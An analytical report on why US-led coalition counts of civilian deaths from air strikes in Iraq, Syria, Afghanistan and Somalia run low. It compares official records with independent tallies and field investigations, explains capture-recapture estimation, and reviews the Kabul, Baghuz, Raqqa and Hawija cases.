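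The Iraqi air force had bombed the same towns, so Khan and Gopal still had to work out which strikes were the coalition's. They sent the coordinates to American analysts at an air base in Qatar, who compared them with the coalition's strike log. The analysts classed a site as a probable coalition strike if it was within 50 metres of a logged strike. Khan and Gopal also tried a looser limit of 600 metres, because they had found coalition videos of direct hits on places where the log showed no strike.

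| Sites included | Strikes | Strikes that killed civilians | Civilians killed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within 50 metres of a logged coalition strike | 30 | 6 | At least 21 |
| Within 600 metres | 65 | 15 | At least 54 |
| All sites, including Iraqi strikes | 103 | About one in five | 75 |

Khan and Gopal found that about a fifth of the strikes killed civilians whichever limit they used, so the result does not depend on resolving every dispute over whose aircraft carried out a strike. According to the coalition's data, 89 of its more than 14,000 air strikes in Iraq had killed civilians, or about one in 157. Khan and Gopal's rate is 31 times as high. When Airwars published *Counting the Uncounted* (2017), the coalition had not acknowledged any of the 75 deaths, including the 21 from strikes that the coalition's own analysts thought it had probably carried out.

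Multiplying the official death toll by 31 would be a mistake, because the sample came from built-up areas, while the 14,000 strikes presumably included many on front lines or in open country, where few civilians remained. The sample was also small. Even if its 30 strikes had been chosen at random, the true rate could be anywhere from about 10 to 37 per cent. But even 10 per cent is about fifteen times the coalition's rate, and some of the sample's biases would lead it to understate civilian deaths. It left out western Mosul, where the bombing may have killed the most civilians, and the families of Islamic State members had fled or been detained, so nobody was there to report their children's deaths.

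The sample also tested Airwars' count. In the centre of Qaiyara, an area of about one square mile, 13 of 40 strikes killed 43 civilians. Khan said that at least two strikes in the Qaiyara sample certainly matched incidents on Airwars' list. There may have been more matches, but Airwars could have missed most of the deadly strikes in the town. One of the strikes collapsed a staircase on children hiding underneath, killing Riam, aged eight, and Daoud, aged five. No public database had recorded their deaths, and the coalition had not investigated them.

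Airwars did better with a strike on an electrical substation in Aden that killed at least 18 people. Local bloggers and Iraqi news outlets covered it, and Airwars reported it to the coalition, which found "insufficient evidence" of harm to civilians. Chris Woods, then director of Airwars, told Khan and Gopal that his organisation might be significantly undercounting deaths in Iraq because local reporting there was weak. In these three areas, both counts were too low, but the official one was much less accurate.

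A later New York Times investigation started from the military's own casualty files instead of a map of strikes. Its reporters visited a sample of both dismissed and accepted cases and found hundreds of uncounted deaths. They also visited strike sites in Afghanistan that weren't in the files. The investigation was a better test of how well the military judged the reports it received, but it could not show how often strikes killed civilians overall.

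### The deaths that outsiders miss

A leak of military records allowed researchers to check an independent count against soldiers' own reports. In 2010 WikiLeaks published field reports by American troops in Iraq covering 2004 to 2009, which recorded about 66,000 civilian deaths, most of them not caused by American forces. Iraq Body Count, a British group, had been keeping its own list from press reports and other public sources. It records details such as the date, place, weapon and number of dead for each incident, so its entries can be matched with those in the logs. The group estimated that the logs contained about 15,000 civilian deaths missing from its list.

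In *WikiLeaks and Iraq Body Count*, Carpenter, Fuller and Roberts (2013) did their own matching on a random sample of incidents from the logs. They found that Iraq Body Count already had about 46 per cent of the deaths in the sample. It had 94 per cent of the incidents that killed twenty or more people, but only 17 per cent of the killings of a single person. If the sample was typical, Iraq Body Count was missing closer to 35,000 deaths than 15,000. The two estimates probably differ partly because Iraq Body Count also uses morgue totals. A man shot alone in Baghdad might be included in a monthly morgue total without having his own entry to match.

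The logs also had a serious gap. The Guardian reported in 2010 that they showed no civilian deaths from the two battles for Falluja in 2004, in which Iraq Body Count had identified more than 1,200. American forces did much of the fighting there, so it was one of the places where they were most likely to have killed civilians. Elsewhere, American troops had recorded thousands of killings by other people that the press never noticed. The gap does not prove concealment, since bodies are hard to count during a battle, but it means that an organisation's thorough records of other people's violence do not guarantee that it has recorded its own.

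Where a death happens also affects whether outsiders hear of it. Nils Weidmann (2016), in *A Closer Look at Reporting Bias in Conflict Event Data*, compared a database built from media reports with American military records of violence in Afghanistan. Violent events were more likely to appear in the media database if they happened in areas with mobile phone coverage. A strike on a remote village can therefore be missing from a press-based list because nobody there could call a journalist.

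Investigators on the ground can miss deaths as well. Amnesty looked into the April 2018 strike near El Burr, Somalia, but left it out of its March 2019 report because it couldn't verify what happened. In response to the report, Africa Command reviewed its records and admitted the first two of the three deaths. For a time, these were the only deaths on the official list for Somalia.

### Estimating the deaths on neither list

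Two incomplete lists can be used to estimate how many deaths are missing from both. The method is called capture-recapture, because biologists developed it to count animals by catching some, marking them, releasing them and seeing how many turned up in a second catch. Suppose a military lists 60 deaths and an NGO lists 150, and 30 people are on both lists. The NGO found 30 of the military's 60, or half. If it also found half of all the deaths, its 150 must be half of the total, which is therefore 300. In general:

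**Estimated total = deaths on the first list × deaths on the second list ÷ deaths on both lists**

Here the estimated total is 60 × 150 / 30 = 300 deaths. The two lists together name 180 different people, because 30 of the 210 entries are duplicates, so an estimated 120 deaths are on neither list.

The estimate can be wrong because it assumes that the NGO finds the same share of all deaths as it finds of the deaths on the military's list. This holds if being on one list makes a death neither more nor less likely to be on the other. Suppose instead that the NGO sends its list to the military, which checks it and accepts 30 deaths it had missed. The military's list grows to 90 and the overlap to 60, so the estimate falls to 90 × 150 / 60 = 225. The official count is now more accurate, but the estimate is worse because it implies that 45 deaths are on neither list, when there are still 120.

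Real military lists depend on outsiders in this way. Donatella Rovera, who led Amnesty's research in Raqqa, told The World that NGOs were the first to document most of the cases the Pentagon counted there. The military's few admissions of civilian casualties in Yemen during Trump's first term also followed work by journalists or NGOs.

The estimate will also be too low if the same deaths are easy for everyone to find. In this invented example, each list contains 80 per cent of the deaths from large strikes and 20 per cent of those from small ones:

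| | True deaths | On list A | On list B | On both | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large strikes | 100 | 80 | 80 | 64 | 100 |
| Small strikes | 200 | 40 | 40 | 8 | 200 |
| Both together | 300 | 120 | 120 | 72 | 200 |

The formula gives the right answer for each size of strike, but applying it to all the deaths at once gives a total that is a third too low. Analysts can reduce this error by making separate estimates for large and small strikes, or for cities and villages, and adding them up. Judging by the Iraq logs, the difference between large and small incidents can be even greater in practice. With a third list, analysts can also test whether any two of the lists overlap more than expected.

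Other errors push the estimate up. If one list spells a victim's name differently or puts the strike in the next village, the analyst may miss a match. Finding only 20 of the 30 shared deaths in the original example would raise the estimate from 300 to 450. False reports also raise the estimate, because they lengthen one list without adding to the overlap. When the lists don't overlap at all, as with Amnesty's report and the first official admission in Somalia, the formula would divide by zero.

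The largest pair of lists, the coalition's and Airwars' for Iraq and Syria, can't be used for this purpose as it stands, because Airwars adds the coalition's admissions to its own total. Nearly every death the coalition has admitted should therefore be on both lists. If all 1,475 were, the formula would give 1,475 × 8,264 / 1,475 = 8,264, which is Airwars' minimum again and implies that nobody is missing. The deaths of Riam and Daoud in Qaiyara show that this is wrong.

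A military could make the method work by publishing how it first learned of each death. Analysts could then leave out the deaths the military had learned about from the NGO. In the example where the military's list grew to 90, that would remove 30 deaths and leave the 60 the military had found on its own, and the estimate would return to 300.

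## Why do military investigations miss deaths?

The American military has missed civilian deaths at all four steps toward an official count. Some events went unreported, and officers closed other reports early, rejected them on thin evidence, or left victims out of cases they accepted. The limits of aircraft cameras explain some of the missed deaths. Officers could have avoided missing some of the others by searching more widely, watching the video for longer or talking to a witness.

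### Events that nobody reports

After air strikes in Afghanistan in 2010, analysts judged the damage from aircraft video, and troops later investigated some of the sites on the ground. McNerney and colleagues cite a study of 21 such cases. In 19 of them, the troops found civilian casualties that the analysts had missed. The Intercept's *U.S. Military Rarely Visits Bomb Sites or Talks to Survivors* gives the same rate, about 90 per cent, and traces it to an unpublished Defense Department study.

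The rate of nine in ten may not hold for deadly strikes in general. If commanders mainly sent troops to places where villagers disputed video that showed no casualties, the sample would exaggerate how often analysts miss them. With only 21 cases, even a random sample would leave a true rate anywhere from about 70 to 99 per cent plausible. But a miss rate of 70 per cent would still make video poor evidence that nobody died.

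Video shows a person killed in the open or in a car much better than it shows a family under a collapsed roof. The official review traced 58 per cent of casualties to outside reports, yet military sources had identified 168 of the 191 incidents that the military accepted in the war against Islamic State. McNerney and colleagues explain that the military tends to notice small incidents itself but often misses strikes on buildings, which kill more people. Lists based on press reports tend to miss small incidents instead, as Iraq Body Count's record on single killings showed.

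People under bombardment also behave in ways that hide them from aircraft. Neighbours often crowded into one house for safety, yet the New York Times investigation of the military's casualty files, reproduced on The Pulitzer Prizes' *Finalist* page, found officers arguing that a building was empty because residents would have left at the sound of aircraft. After a strike, rescuers frequently waited before approaching because they feared that a pilot would take them for fighters and bomb again. By the time they approached, the aircraft might have stopped filming. Commanders were short of surveillance drones, and McNerney and colleagues note that attention turned to the next target once a mission was complete.

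Troops on the ground can see more, but they have to be willing to report it. Dan Mahanty of CIVIC cites a survey of American personnel in Iraq in which only 55 per cent of soldiers and 40 per cent of marines said they would report a member of their unit for injuring or killing a civilian. *In Search of Answers* (Mahanty, 2020) describes cases in which an investigating officer suspected that someone had falsified the first report to hide civilian harm.

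Other soldiers reported deaths that no outsider would have noticed. In June 2008 an American squad in eastern Afghanistan shot Naiz Mohamed, who was digging an irrigation ditch with his son, because a company commander thought they were planting a bomb. No journalist or NGO noticed, but the squad inspected the site, realised the mistake and told its command post. A commander appointed an investigating officer the next day.

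When troops don't report civilian deaths, survivors need someone else to report them to. In late 2021, after the Taliban's return to power had made rural Afghanistan more accessible, the Times visited 15 households in a southern hamlet. The households had lost an average of five civilian relatives each, most of them in air strikes. Most residents of the area had never spoken to a journalist, and no Pentagon press release mentioned the incidents they described. One hamlet can't represent the whole country, but the military had little chance of assessing these roughly 75 deaths because hardly anyone had reported them.

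### Reports that officers close early

The military's casualty files are the best evidence of how it handles the reports it receives. The Times began requesting them under the Freedom of Information Act in March 2017, then sued the Defense Department and Central Command. It received 1,311 of at least 2,866 files on air strikes in Iraq and Syria between September 2014 and January 2018, ranging from brief first reviews to full assessments. The military had accepted 216 of the reports in these files, about one in six. That share could be different in the unreleased files.

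Officers closed more than half of the rejected reports because they found no matching strike in the area, or found too many possible matches and too little detail to choose between them. They closed about another quarter because the report lacked information such as a specific location or a 48-hour period in which the strike had happened. Most of the rejected reports were closed before anyone reviewed the video, so the limits of cameras can't explain most of the rejections, although they help explain why the military hadn't noticed the deaths itself. Some of the rejections were presumably right, since Iraqi, Syrian and Russian aircraft were bombing the same countries.

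Investigators missed other deaths because they looked in the wrong place. In January 2017 people on social media reported that a strike had hit a funeral in the al-Shifaa neighbourhood of West Mosul. An officer searched the logs for strikes on the nearest cemetery, found none and closed the case. But Muslims rarely hold funerals at cemeteries, and a video posted with the reports showed the entrance to a house. The mourners had gathered at the home of a colonel who had died four days earlier, and the Times found that the bomb killed 11 of them. The strike may well have been in the logs, but the officer had searched only for strikes on the cemetery.

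Airwars examined 70 files on reports it had sent to the coalition. According to Responsible Statecraft, only seven passed the first review, a list of yes-or-no questions on which any "no" led to rejection. Such a checklist can reject many true reports even if each question seems reasonable. If a true report had an independent 90 per cent chance of passing each of five questions, it would have only a 59 per cent chance of passing all five.

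Airwars found that the coalition accepted three of the 70 reports, about 4 per cent, and opened a formal investigation into none. The acceptance rate for all the files that the Times received was 16 per cent, probably because that set includes incidents the military had reported itself. In 15 of the 70 cases, officers closed the file rather than search several areas. Airwars acknowledges that local reports from urban battles often combined casualties from different places, which makes them hard to match with a single bomb. But searching three neighbourhoods instead of one takes more time and doesn't require better technology.

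A wider search helps only if the strike is in the records. McNerney and colleagues found that staff sometimes typed strikes into the log by hand and made errors. Some members of the coalition's assessment cell couldn't open the official damage reports, which were on a classified network. When the coalition replaced the system that stored its strike video, an official had to fly to another country to collect a copy of the old database. Strikes in defence of troops under attack were often the hardest to check, because nobody had prepared a file on the target beforehand. One American operator knew that data was missing but couldn't say how much.

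The military could reconstruct events when it tried hard enough. After an intense series of strikes in Iraq, a team of ten worked solely on establishing the sequence of three days of coalition bombing, to find out whether a coalition bomb had hit a particular building. Few reports of civilian deaths received comparable effort.

Bad records can also add deaths to a count. The Intercept (2021) reported that the Pentagon had wrongly told Congress that American forces killed 21 civilians in Iraq and Syria. Close allies had killed them, and the Pentagon withdrew the claim after Airwars pointed out the mistake. The error inflated the American count but not the coalition's total.

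### What investigators treat as proof

Even formal investigations, the military's most thorough kind, often lack evidence from civilians. *In Search of Answers*, by the Center for Civilians in Conflict (CIVIC) and Columbia Law School's Human Rights Institute, draws on 228 of these investigations from Afghanistan, Iraq and Syria, dating from 2002 to 2015, and on interviews with officers, officials and human rights experts between 2017 and 2019. Central Command had released the investigation files, and most of the investigations followed Army Regulation 15-6.

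| | 228 formal investigations, 2002–2015 | 1,311 casualty files, 2014–2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Countries | Afghanistan, Iraq, Syria | Iraq, Syria |
| Investigators visited the site | 16%, or about 36 cases | 1 case |
| Investigators interviewed civilian witnesses | 21.5%, or 49 cases | 2 cases |

The sample of 228 leaves out incidents that commanders chose not to investigate and files that Central Command did not release, so it may make the military look more careful than it was. It could also make the military look less careful, because an officer could have visited a site without recording it. Just Security's *Why the US Military Needs to Rethink How It Investigates Civilian Harm* describes some officers who found substitutes for site visits, such as asking witnesses to come to a safer place or local partners to collect photographs. Most of the officers who lacked such evidence gave no reason,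 and their superiors accepted the findings anyway.

A lack of ground troops explains part of the difference between the two columns. But Mahanty says investigators neglected civilian witnesses even where the United States had large forces nearby, so a lack of troops can't fully explain the first column.

Investigators can sometimes establish that somebody died without visiting the site. In 78 per cent of the Afghan investigations, officers confirmed the harm without a site visit or an interview with a civilian witness. Many of these cases probably involved little doubt, since American personnel had made the first report in about 60 per cent of the investigations up to 2014. But confirming one death is easier than finding all of them, and the 78 per cent figure does not measure how complete the death tolls were.

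Without witnesses, assessors depended heavily on video. McNerney and colleagues collected more than 3,000 military documents on strikes and casualties and read a random sample. They found that assessors tended to reject a report of deaths in a building when the military confirmed that it had struck the building but its video neither showed casualties nor ruled them out. In effect, assessors required positive proof from the military's own sources, a higher standard than "more likely than not". They reversed several of these decisions when more military footage turned up.

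One such rejection concerned a school near Raqqa that American aircraft bombed in March 2017. The military changed its mind only after Human Rights Watch interviewed local people, including victims' relatives. Central Command (CENTCOM) later listed 40 civilians killed at a "multifunctional center", the military's term for the school.

Assessors could reject such reports without meaning to raise the standard, simply by trusting their cameras too much. Suppose that a neighbour's report and a matching strike make it 60 per cent likely that civilians died in a house, and that the video shows no casualties. If video misses the casualties in 90 per cent of deadly strikes on houses, and never shows casualties where there were none, the probability barely falls:

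**0.6 × 0.9 ÷ (0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 1) = 0.57**

At 57 per cent, the report still passes the official test. An assessor who believes that video misses only 10 per cent of deadly strikes would replace the 0.9 with 0.1, get 13 per cent and reject the report. Both assessors apply the same standard and disagree only about how often video misses deaths.

Investigations can also miss deaths when the footage is too short. On 6 January 2017 a strike in the Zerai neighbourhood of Mosul killed 16 civilians, including three of Rafi al-Iraqi's children. The military had 82 seconds of footage from after the strike, saw no dead civilians in it and rejected the report of civilian deaths. Islamic State's media agency had filmed rescuers carrying out bodies, and although its videos were propaganda, this one was accurate. The military accepted the deaths in September 2020, after years of questions from the Times.

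Assessors were sometimes stricter with witnesses than with their own evidence. They rejected the report on the electrical substation in eastern Mosul partly because one witness's account of the bombs did not match the military's imagery. He correctly said there were three, but also said the last fell 15 minutes after the second and failed to explode. By contrast, a special operations unit took only one paragraph to dismiss a claim that its strike near Raqqa had killed as many as nine civilians. The unit said it had reviewed its strikes in the area and found no evidence of civilian casualties.

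### Victims missing from accepted cases

About 37 per cent of the reports that the military accepted followed investigations on the ground by journalists or NGOs. In those cases, the military's death tolls were close to the outside investigators' tolls. In the others, the Times found nearly twice as many casualties as the military had acknowledged. The comparison is based on sites where reporters could find the exact point of impact and talk to survivors, so it may not hold for every accepted case. Still, the difference suggests that the military's count can't be trusted unless someone has visited the site.

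A strike near Mosul University in June 2016 killed five civilians and wounded four. The military reported only two injuries, both to people visible in the footage before the bomb fell. It missed a man in a tree-filled courtyard, another at a fruit stand under a tarpaulin and a third under the awning of an ice cream shop.

American special forces bombed the Syrian hamlet of Tokhar in July 2016 and reported killing 85 fighters. A formal investigation concluded that between seven and 24 civilians might have died among them. The Times visited in 2018, documented the names of the civilians killed in each of four houses, and put the number of civilians killed at more than 120. Residents said Islamic State had not been near the houses.

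Even a case the military accepts can add nothing to its count of civilian deaths. In June 2015 a strike on a car-bomb factory in Hawija, Iraq, set off an enormous explosion, and a military investigation found that as many as 70 civilians had died. The coalition's headquarters, CJTF-OIR, eventually listed the strike in its *Monthly Civilian Casualty Report*, but it gave the toll as an "unknown number" rather than a more informative range, because it could not confirm a figure through its assessment process.

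Assessors may also record a dead civilian as an enemy. They start from the intelligence that led to the strike, so if it wrongly identified a farmer as a fighter, they are likely to repeat the mistake unless they talk to someone who knew him. The military's records listed misidentification as a factor in only 4 per cent of accepted cases, but at the sites the Times visited, it was a major factor in 17 per cent of incidents, which accounted for nearly a third of the casualties. Lawrence Lewis, a former Pentagon adviser who worked on the 2018 official review, and a colleague had predicted in a dissenting footnote that the military would systematically undercount such errors because it had so few troops on the ground.

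### The people who review the reports

In October 2020 the coalition's assessment cell for Iraq and Syria consisted of a field artillery officer, an infantryman and an intelligence analyst, all of whom had other duties. McNerney and colleagues found that such cells often relied on junior staff with no formal training in the work. An officer with training or local knowledge might have known not to look for a Muslim funeral in a cemetery. The staff also had no clear guidance on how far to pursue a report or what to do when sources conflicted. An official at Africa Command called its cell an assignment that "no one wants to handle".

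Two of the RAND researchers, McNerney and Gabrielle Tarini, later wrote in RAND's *Trying to Forestall the Next Civilian Casualty Horror* (2022) that officers had processed hundreds of reports a day at the height of the war. That is hard to reconcile with the known total of 2,866 files for more than three years of bombing, though the daily figure may include duplicates and individual social media posts. Even 2,866 reports were too many for three people with other jobs to investigate properly.

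The same article argues that self-assessment is prone to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes. Officers approve a strike because they expect few or no civilian casualties, so afterwards they see little point in searching for any. In many of the files the Times received, the command that approved a strike was also responsible for examining it. Captain Bill Urban, a spokesman for Central Command, agreed that confirmation bias was "a real concern".

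Airwars and researchers at four universities have been coding more than a thousand of the declassified files. Before the full analysis, Airwars (2023) published excerpts that show how such bias can persist despite good surveillance. Coalition forces watched a building in Raqqa for six hours in December 2016 and thought they saw weapons and tactical vests that weren't there. The strike that followed killed at least seven civilians. In Ramadi in 2015, operators watched a man drag an "unknown heavy object" into a building, which they then bombed. When analysts later played the footage on a 62-inch screen, they realised that the object was probably a child. Airwars says that reviewers looked at better images in cases like these only because someone had alleged civilian harm. Airwars picked the excerpts to illustrate a pattern, so they can't show how common such errors were.

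Fear of punishment can also discourage people from investigating. The service members McNerney and colleagues interviewed were apprehensive about formal investigations, with some reason, since several investigation reports recommended disciplinary action. Short assessments carried much less risk. None of the files the Times received contained a finding of wrongdoing, and assessors recommended a full investigation in fewer than 12 per cent of the cases they accepted. A commander worried about his unit therefore had a motive to settle for an assessment, although lack of time would have led to the same choice.

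In *Towards Accountability*, John Ramming Chappell, then a law student at Georgetown University, argues that international law requires the United States to investigate alleged war crimes. The paper recounts the bombing of a crowd of mostly women and children at Baghuz, Syria, in March 2019. The military first estimated that about 70 people had died, and an Air Force lawyer flagged the strike as a possible war crime. But the military did not investigate at the time, and coalition forces bulldozed the site. After The New York Times exposed the strike in 2021, a Defense Department investigation criticised the initial review but found no violation of the law of war.

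### Unable or unwilling?

The Pentagon attributes the gaps mainly to the conditions of war. Urban told the Times that investigators in hostile territory might be unable to visit a site or interview people there, and that reaching different conclusions from outside groups did not make the military's efforts less sincere. In 2018 the Pentagon also said that its count differed from those of outside groups partly because it had access to "operational planning and intelligence sources" that they lacked, the Virginia Gazette (2018) reported.

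With this access, the military can establish whose aircraft struck a building and sometimes show that a supposed civilian was a fighter, but the access is much less useful for finding out who was inside. It also makes the early rejections harder to excuse, because the military should have its greatest advantage over outsiders in matching reports to strikes.

CENTCOM has said that rejecting a report as "non-credible" often means a lack of evidence and does not rule out civilian deaths. CJTF-OIR's *Monthly Civilian Casualty Report* said that the coalition welcomed information from any source and routinely reopened closed cases. But rejected reports add no deaths to the official total, so if many of them are really unresolved, that total is a minimum rather than an estimate of how many civilians died.

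There is also evidence that the coalition acted in good faith and was not trying to hide every death. Airwars' *2019 Interim Better Practice Recommendations for DoD* (2019) notes that the coalition had sent Airwars more than 100 requests for information, and that reports from Airwars had led to more accepted cases than those from any other outside source. The coalition's own personnel also reported many of the incidents it accepted.

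The evidence of deliberate concealment is more alarming but weaker. An anonymous analyst who captured strike imagery told the Times that superior officers would often tell camera operators to "look somewhere else" when they knew they had hit a bad target. The files don't show how often this happened. Lewis said the military cut almost all of his findings from the 2018 review, which suggests it was unwilling to publish lessons but doesn't show that anyone hid individual deaths.

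Most of the errors made the count smaller, but that doesn't prove bad faith. A camera that can't see through a roof will miss many real bodies and rarely show ones that aren't there, so even an honest assessor who trusts it will undercount. Errors in strike logs are better evidence of whether there was bad faith, because a careless clerk should sometimes attribute deaths to the military that it didn't cause, as happened with the 21 people whom allies had killed.

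The difficulty and danger of a skipped step are a better guide to whether investigators were unwilling to look. Sending them into territory held by Islamic State could have got them killed, so it would be unfair to call their absence unwillingness. Searching a second neighbourhood or watching the video on a larger screen was easy and safe. Officers who skipped steps like these either lacked time, because their commanders had given the work too few people, or did not want to know, and the files rarely show which.

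Comparing units that fought the same war with similar equipment could help show whether technology alone explains the gaps in the files. The Times found that omissions and missing documents were often associated with Talon Anvil, the secret special operations unit that ordered the Baghuz strike. If technology were the only problem, the gaps would probably be spread more evenly across units. But Talon Anvil also directed a large share of the strikes in Syria, so it would have had many incomplete files even if it had been no worse than other units.

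The military could run a more direct test by drawing a random sample of rejected reports, removing the names of the units involved, and giving the cases to a second team with the same records. If that team accepted many of them, the first team's bias or lack of effort would be the likely cause. If it accepted few, but witnesses on the ground then confirmed deaths that both teams had missed, the problem would be the records and cameras.

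Neglect probably explains more of the missing deaths than deliberate concealment. McNerney and Tarini describe civilian harm at the Pentagon as "important to everyone but a priority for no one". A military study warned in 2010 that the data needed to learn from civilian casualties did not exist in a usable form, and McNerney and colleagues found the same problem a decade later. In 2010 the military could plausibly have said it was unable to produce usable data, but by 2020 it had known about the problem for ten years and had not fixed it.

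## When have military investigations come closer to the truth?

Military investigators have corrected some of their mistakes, usually after somebody outside the military found victims they had missed. In December 2017 the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the most senior American officer, ordered a review of civilian casualties from strikes in the Middle East, Afghanistan and Africa since 2015. Just Security reports that James Mattis, then Secretary of Defense, had asked for the review after several troubling news stories. Mattis also met NGOs that month to hear their concerns, according to the Department of Defense's *Report on Civilian Casualty Policy* (2019).

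The Joint Staff's review, finished in April 2018, found that outside reports accounted for 58 per cent of the civilian casualties the department had identified from 2015 to 2017, according to McNerney and colleagues. Without the reports, the department might have missed these casualties. The figure covers only casualties that the department accepted, so it doesn't measure the share of all civilian casualties that outsiders found.

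Outsiders found only 23 of the 191 incidents that the military accepted in the war against Islamic State. If those 23 accounted for 58 per cent of the casualties, the average incident found by outsiders involved about ten times as many casualties as the average incident found internally. The incident count and the casualty share may not cover exactly the same operations, so this ratio is rough.

The review relied on interviews with military personnel, so it could miss cases of mistaken identity that they hadn't noticed, such as when a pilot wrongly believed he had killed a fighter. According to the Nuhanovic Foundation's *Review of Civilian Casualties resulting from United States operations*, Lawrence Lewis and a colleague pointed out in their dissenting footnote that personnel "are generally unaware of misidentifications when they occur".

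### Kabul, August 2021

On 29 August 2021 an American drone strike in Kabul killed ten people. Officials said it had hit an Islamic State militant and called the strike "righteous". Nineteen days later the Pentagon admitted that all ten were civilians, including seven children and the intended target, an aid worker named Zemari Ahmadi (CIVIC 2022, statement to a Senate committee).

The military had followed Ahmadi's car around the city. An official later told investigators that the driver had loaded it "carefully" and "gingerly", and that this contributed to the decision to strike. Airwars notes that The New York Times found Ahmadi had been doing his normal job, which included collecting water for aid distribution. Service members had also taken a large second explosion as evidence of a bomb in the car, but officials later decided that a propane or gas tank was more likely. Much of the original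 evidence hadn't changed, but people interpreted it very differently once they knew who the driver was.

The Air Force's inspector general concluded that confirmation bias had played a critical role. This was probably right, but the military had known about the problem for years. CIVIC points to a 2013 Joint Staff study that had already named misidentification as the main cause of civilian casualties in Afghanistan.

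The number of dead is no longer in serious dispute. CIVIC's remaining complaint was a lack of accountability, which it said had persisted through two decades of such strikes. The public also had to wait until 2023 to read 66 partly redacted pages of the formal investigation, which the Times obtained through a freedom of information request.

Few strikes happen in a capital city where reporters can quickly find the victim's family and colleagues. In May 2023 the American military announced that it had targeted a senior al-Qaeda leader in Syria. Rescue workers reported the same day that the strike had killed Lutfi Hassan Masto, a 60-year-old civilian farmer, alongside his sheep. CNN revealed more than a month later that the military had decided to open a formal investigation.

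### Baghuz, March 2019

The bombing of the crowd at Baghuz shows that a second investigation can explain what went wrong with the first without settling how many civilians died. The military's internal estimate rose from about 70 dead to 80, but the Defense Department acknowledged no civilian deaths until the Times exposed the strike in November 2021, according to Chappell. Lloyd Austin, then Secretary of Defense, ordered a review shortly afterwards (Human Rights Watch, 2022).

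Army Times' *Four-star to review 2019 Syria strike that killed dozens of civilians* (2021) reported that Austin gave the job to General Michael Garrett, who had led the Army's headquarters for the Middle East until ten days before the strike. Garrett's team of 20 examined 124 documents, 25 earlier reports and 29 hours of video. When he submitted his findings, Austin told him to look more closely at how the military had handled the case after the strike.

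The public received only a two-page summary, U.S. Army Forces Command's *Review of the Civilian Casualty Incident that Occurred on 18 March 2019* (2022). Garrett found that the commander who authorised the strike had repeatedly been assured that no civilians were in the area, and had relied on data that was "not fully accurate". He found no violation of the law of war, but he did find that officers had submitted both the first assessment and the formal investigation late, and that nobody had taken the administrative steps to close the case. Only closed cases went into the reports to Congress, so the strike added no deaths to the official count even though officers had reviewed and investigated it. The case was still open when Garrett wrote his summary, more than three years after the strike.

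Garrett saw no evidence that anyone had meant to conceal the deaths. A critic quoted by Common Dreams (2022) rejected even the finding that reports were late, saying, "We believe there was no reporting." Outsiders can't easily settle the dispute because Garrett's full report is classified.

The number of civilians killed also remained in doubt, and Garrett's summary gives no death toll. According to Shiel, in *The Failures of the Baghuz Strike Investigation*, investigators reportedly found that at least four civilians were killed and 15 were injured. They got that count partly by treating every adult man as a fighter, whether or not he was armed. Many of the men probably were fighters, since this was Islamic State's last stand. But the military first estimated that most of the 70 dead were women and children. A count of four civilians is hard to reconcile with that estimate unless the estimate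 was badly wrong or investigators also counted many of the women and children as fighters. Central Command did argue that some of the women and children might have been fighters.

Shiel adds that the summary doesn't reveal whether Garrett's team spoke to any survivors. Austin's intervention brought the case far more attention, but the methods Garrett described consisted mostly of re-examining the military's own records.

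### Raqqa, June to October 2017

The coalition raised its count for Raqqa in stages, as its staff worked through reports and published the results each month. In its statement for April 2018, six months after the city fell, CENTCOM put the civilian death toll for the whole war at 892 or more. By June 2023 the coalition had admitted 1,437 deaths, according to Airwars. It added about 38 per cent of these after April 2018. Some of the added deaths resulted from later fighting, but others came from strikes that staff had not yet assessed or had wrongly dismissed.

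The coalition's count for Raqqa itself rose only from 159 to 162 after Amnesty published its long investigation on the ground. PAX and Airwars' *Through the Rubble* (2020) still put the toll at 1,600 or more.

The two sides never resolved their disagreement over the other deaths, although both could have been honest if the coalition's strike records were incomplete.

A shortage of staff probably made things worse. The coalition began April 2018 with 476 open reports, received four more that month and finished 159. It accepted five of these (3 per cent), covering nine deaths, rejected 149 and set aside five as duplicates. By April 2017 it had accepted 118 of the 440 reports it had received (27 per cent), according to an official statement archived by Airwars. The April 2018 rate may have been lower because staff had left the weakest reports until last, or because they were rushing to clear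 the backlog. Human Rights First (2018) complained that 450 reports from 2017 were still open when the department sent its annual report to Congress that June, and that the annual report gave only totals instead of listing individual operations.

### Hawija, June 2015

Two Dutch F-16s struck the car-bomb factory in Hawija, Iraq, on the night of 2 June 2015. The Dutch commander then had to fill in a form that prosecutors use to decide whether to investigate a strike. The form asked only whether he suspected civilian harm, but he ticked "no" because he had seen no "hard evidence", according to Just Security's *The Netherlands Apologizes for Involvement in Hawija Airstrike* (2025). He later told an inquiry that as soon as he saw the footage, he had thought the explosion might have killed civilians.

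American investigators came much closer to the truth within four months of the strike. US Central Command's *CIVCAS at Al Hawijah ISIL VBIED Factory* (2015) called civilian casualties "probable", listed 680 damaged or destroyed buildings and cited news reports of 70 to 74 deaths. But the Dutch defence minister later told the lower house of parliament that Central Command had left Hawija out of its confirmed totals because it never confirmed a number.

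The Dutch didn't receive the American investigation until January 2016. That May, their defence ministry finished its own inquiry into the legality of the strike and possible procedural errors, according to the ministry's reply to a freedom of information request, *Besluit op uw Wob-verzoek* (2020). The Dutch public learned who had dropped the bombs only in 2019, from journalists.

In May 2020 the Dutch House of Representatives voted unanimously for an investigation, and the government appointed an independent commission under Winnie Sorgdrager. The commission's report, published in January 2025, found that at least 70 civilians had died because the intelligence services had failed to notice how much explosive was in the buildings. It also found that both militaries should have known that people lived in the industrial area, including families who had fled fighting elsewhere. The Netherlands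 had posted neither an intelligence officer nor a lawyer to the coalition's air operations centre to check strikes like this one. Dutch News' *Defence minister misinformed parliament on bombing of Hawija* (2025) reported that the commission also concluded that a former defence minister had misled parliament.

Two months later, a crucial piece of evidence that the commission had lacked turned up. It was a video of the area, filmed by a Dutch pilot on the morning after the strike, and the commission had been asking for it since 2021. Service members at one air base denied that the flight had happened, although the ministry's own list of evidence marked the footage as present. In November 2022 the ministry said that staff had judged the video irrelevant and recorded over it. In March 2025 the newspaper de Volkskrant published an article about the missing video, and three days later the minister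 announced that it had been found at an air base. An archive team had made it searchable in November 2024, while the commission was still working.

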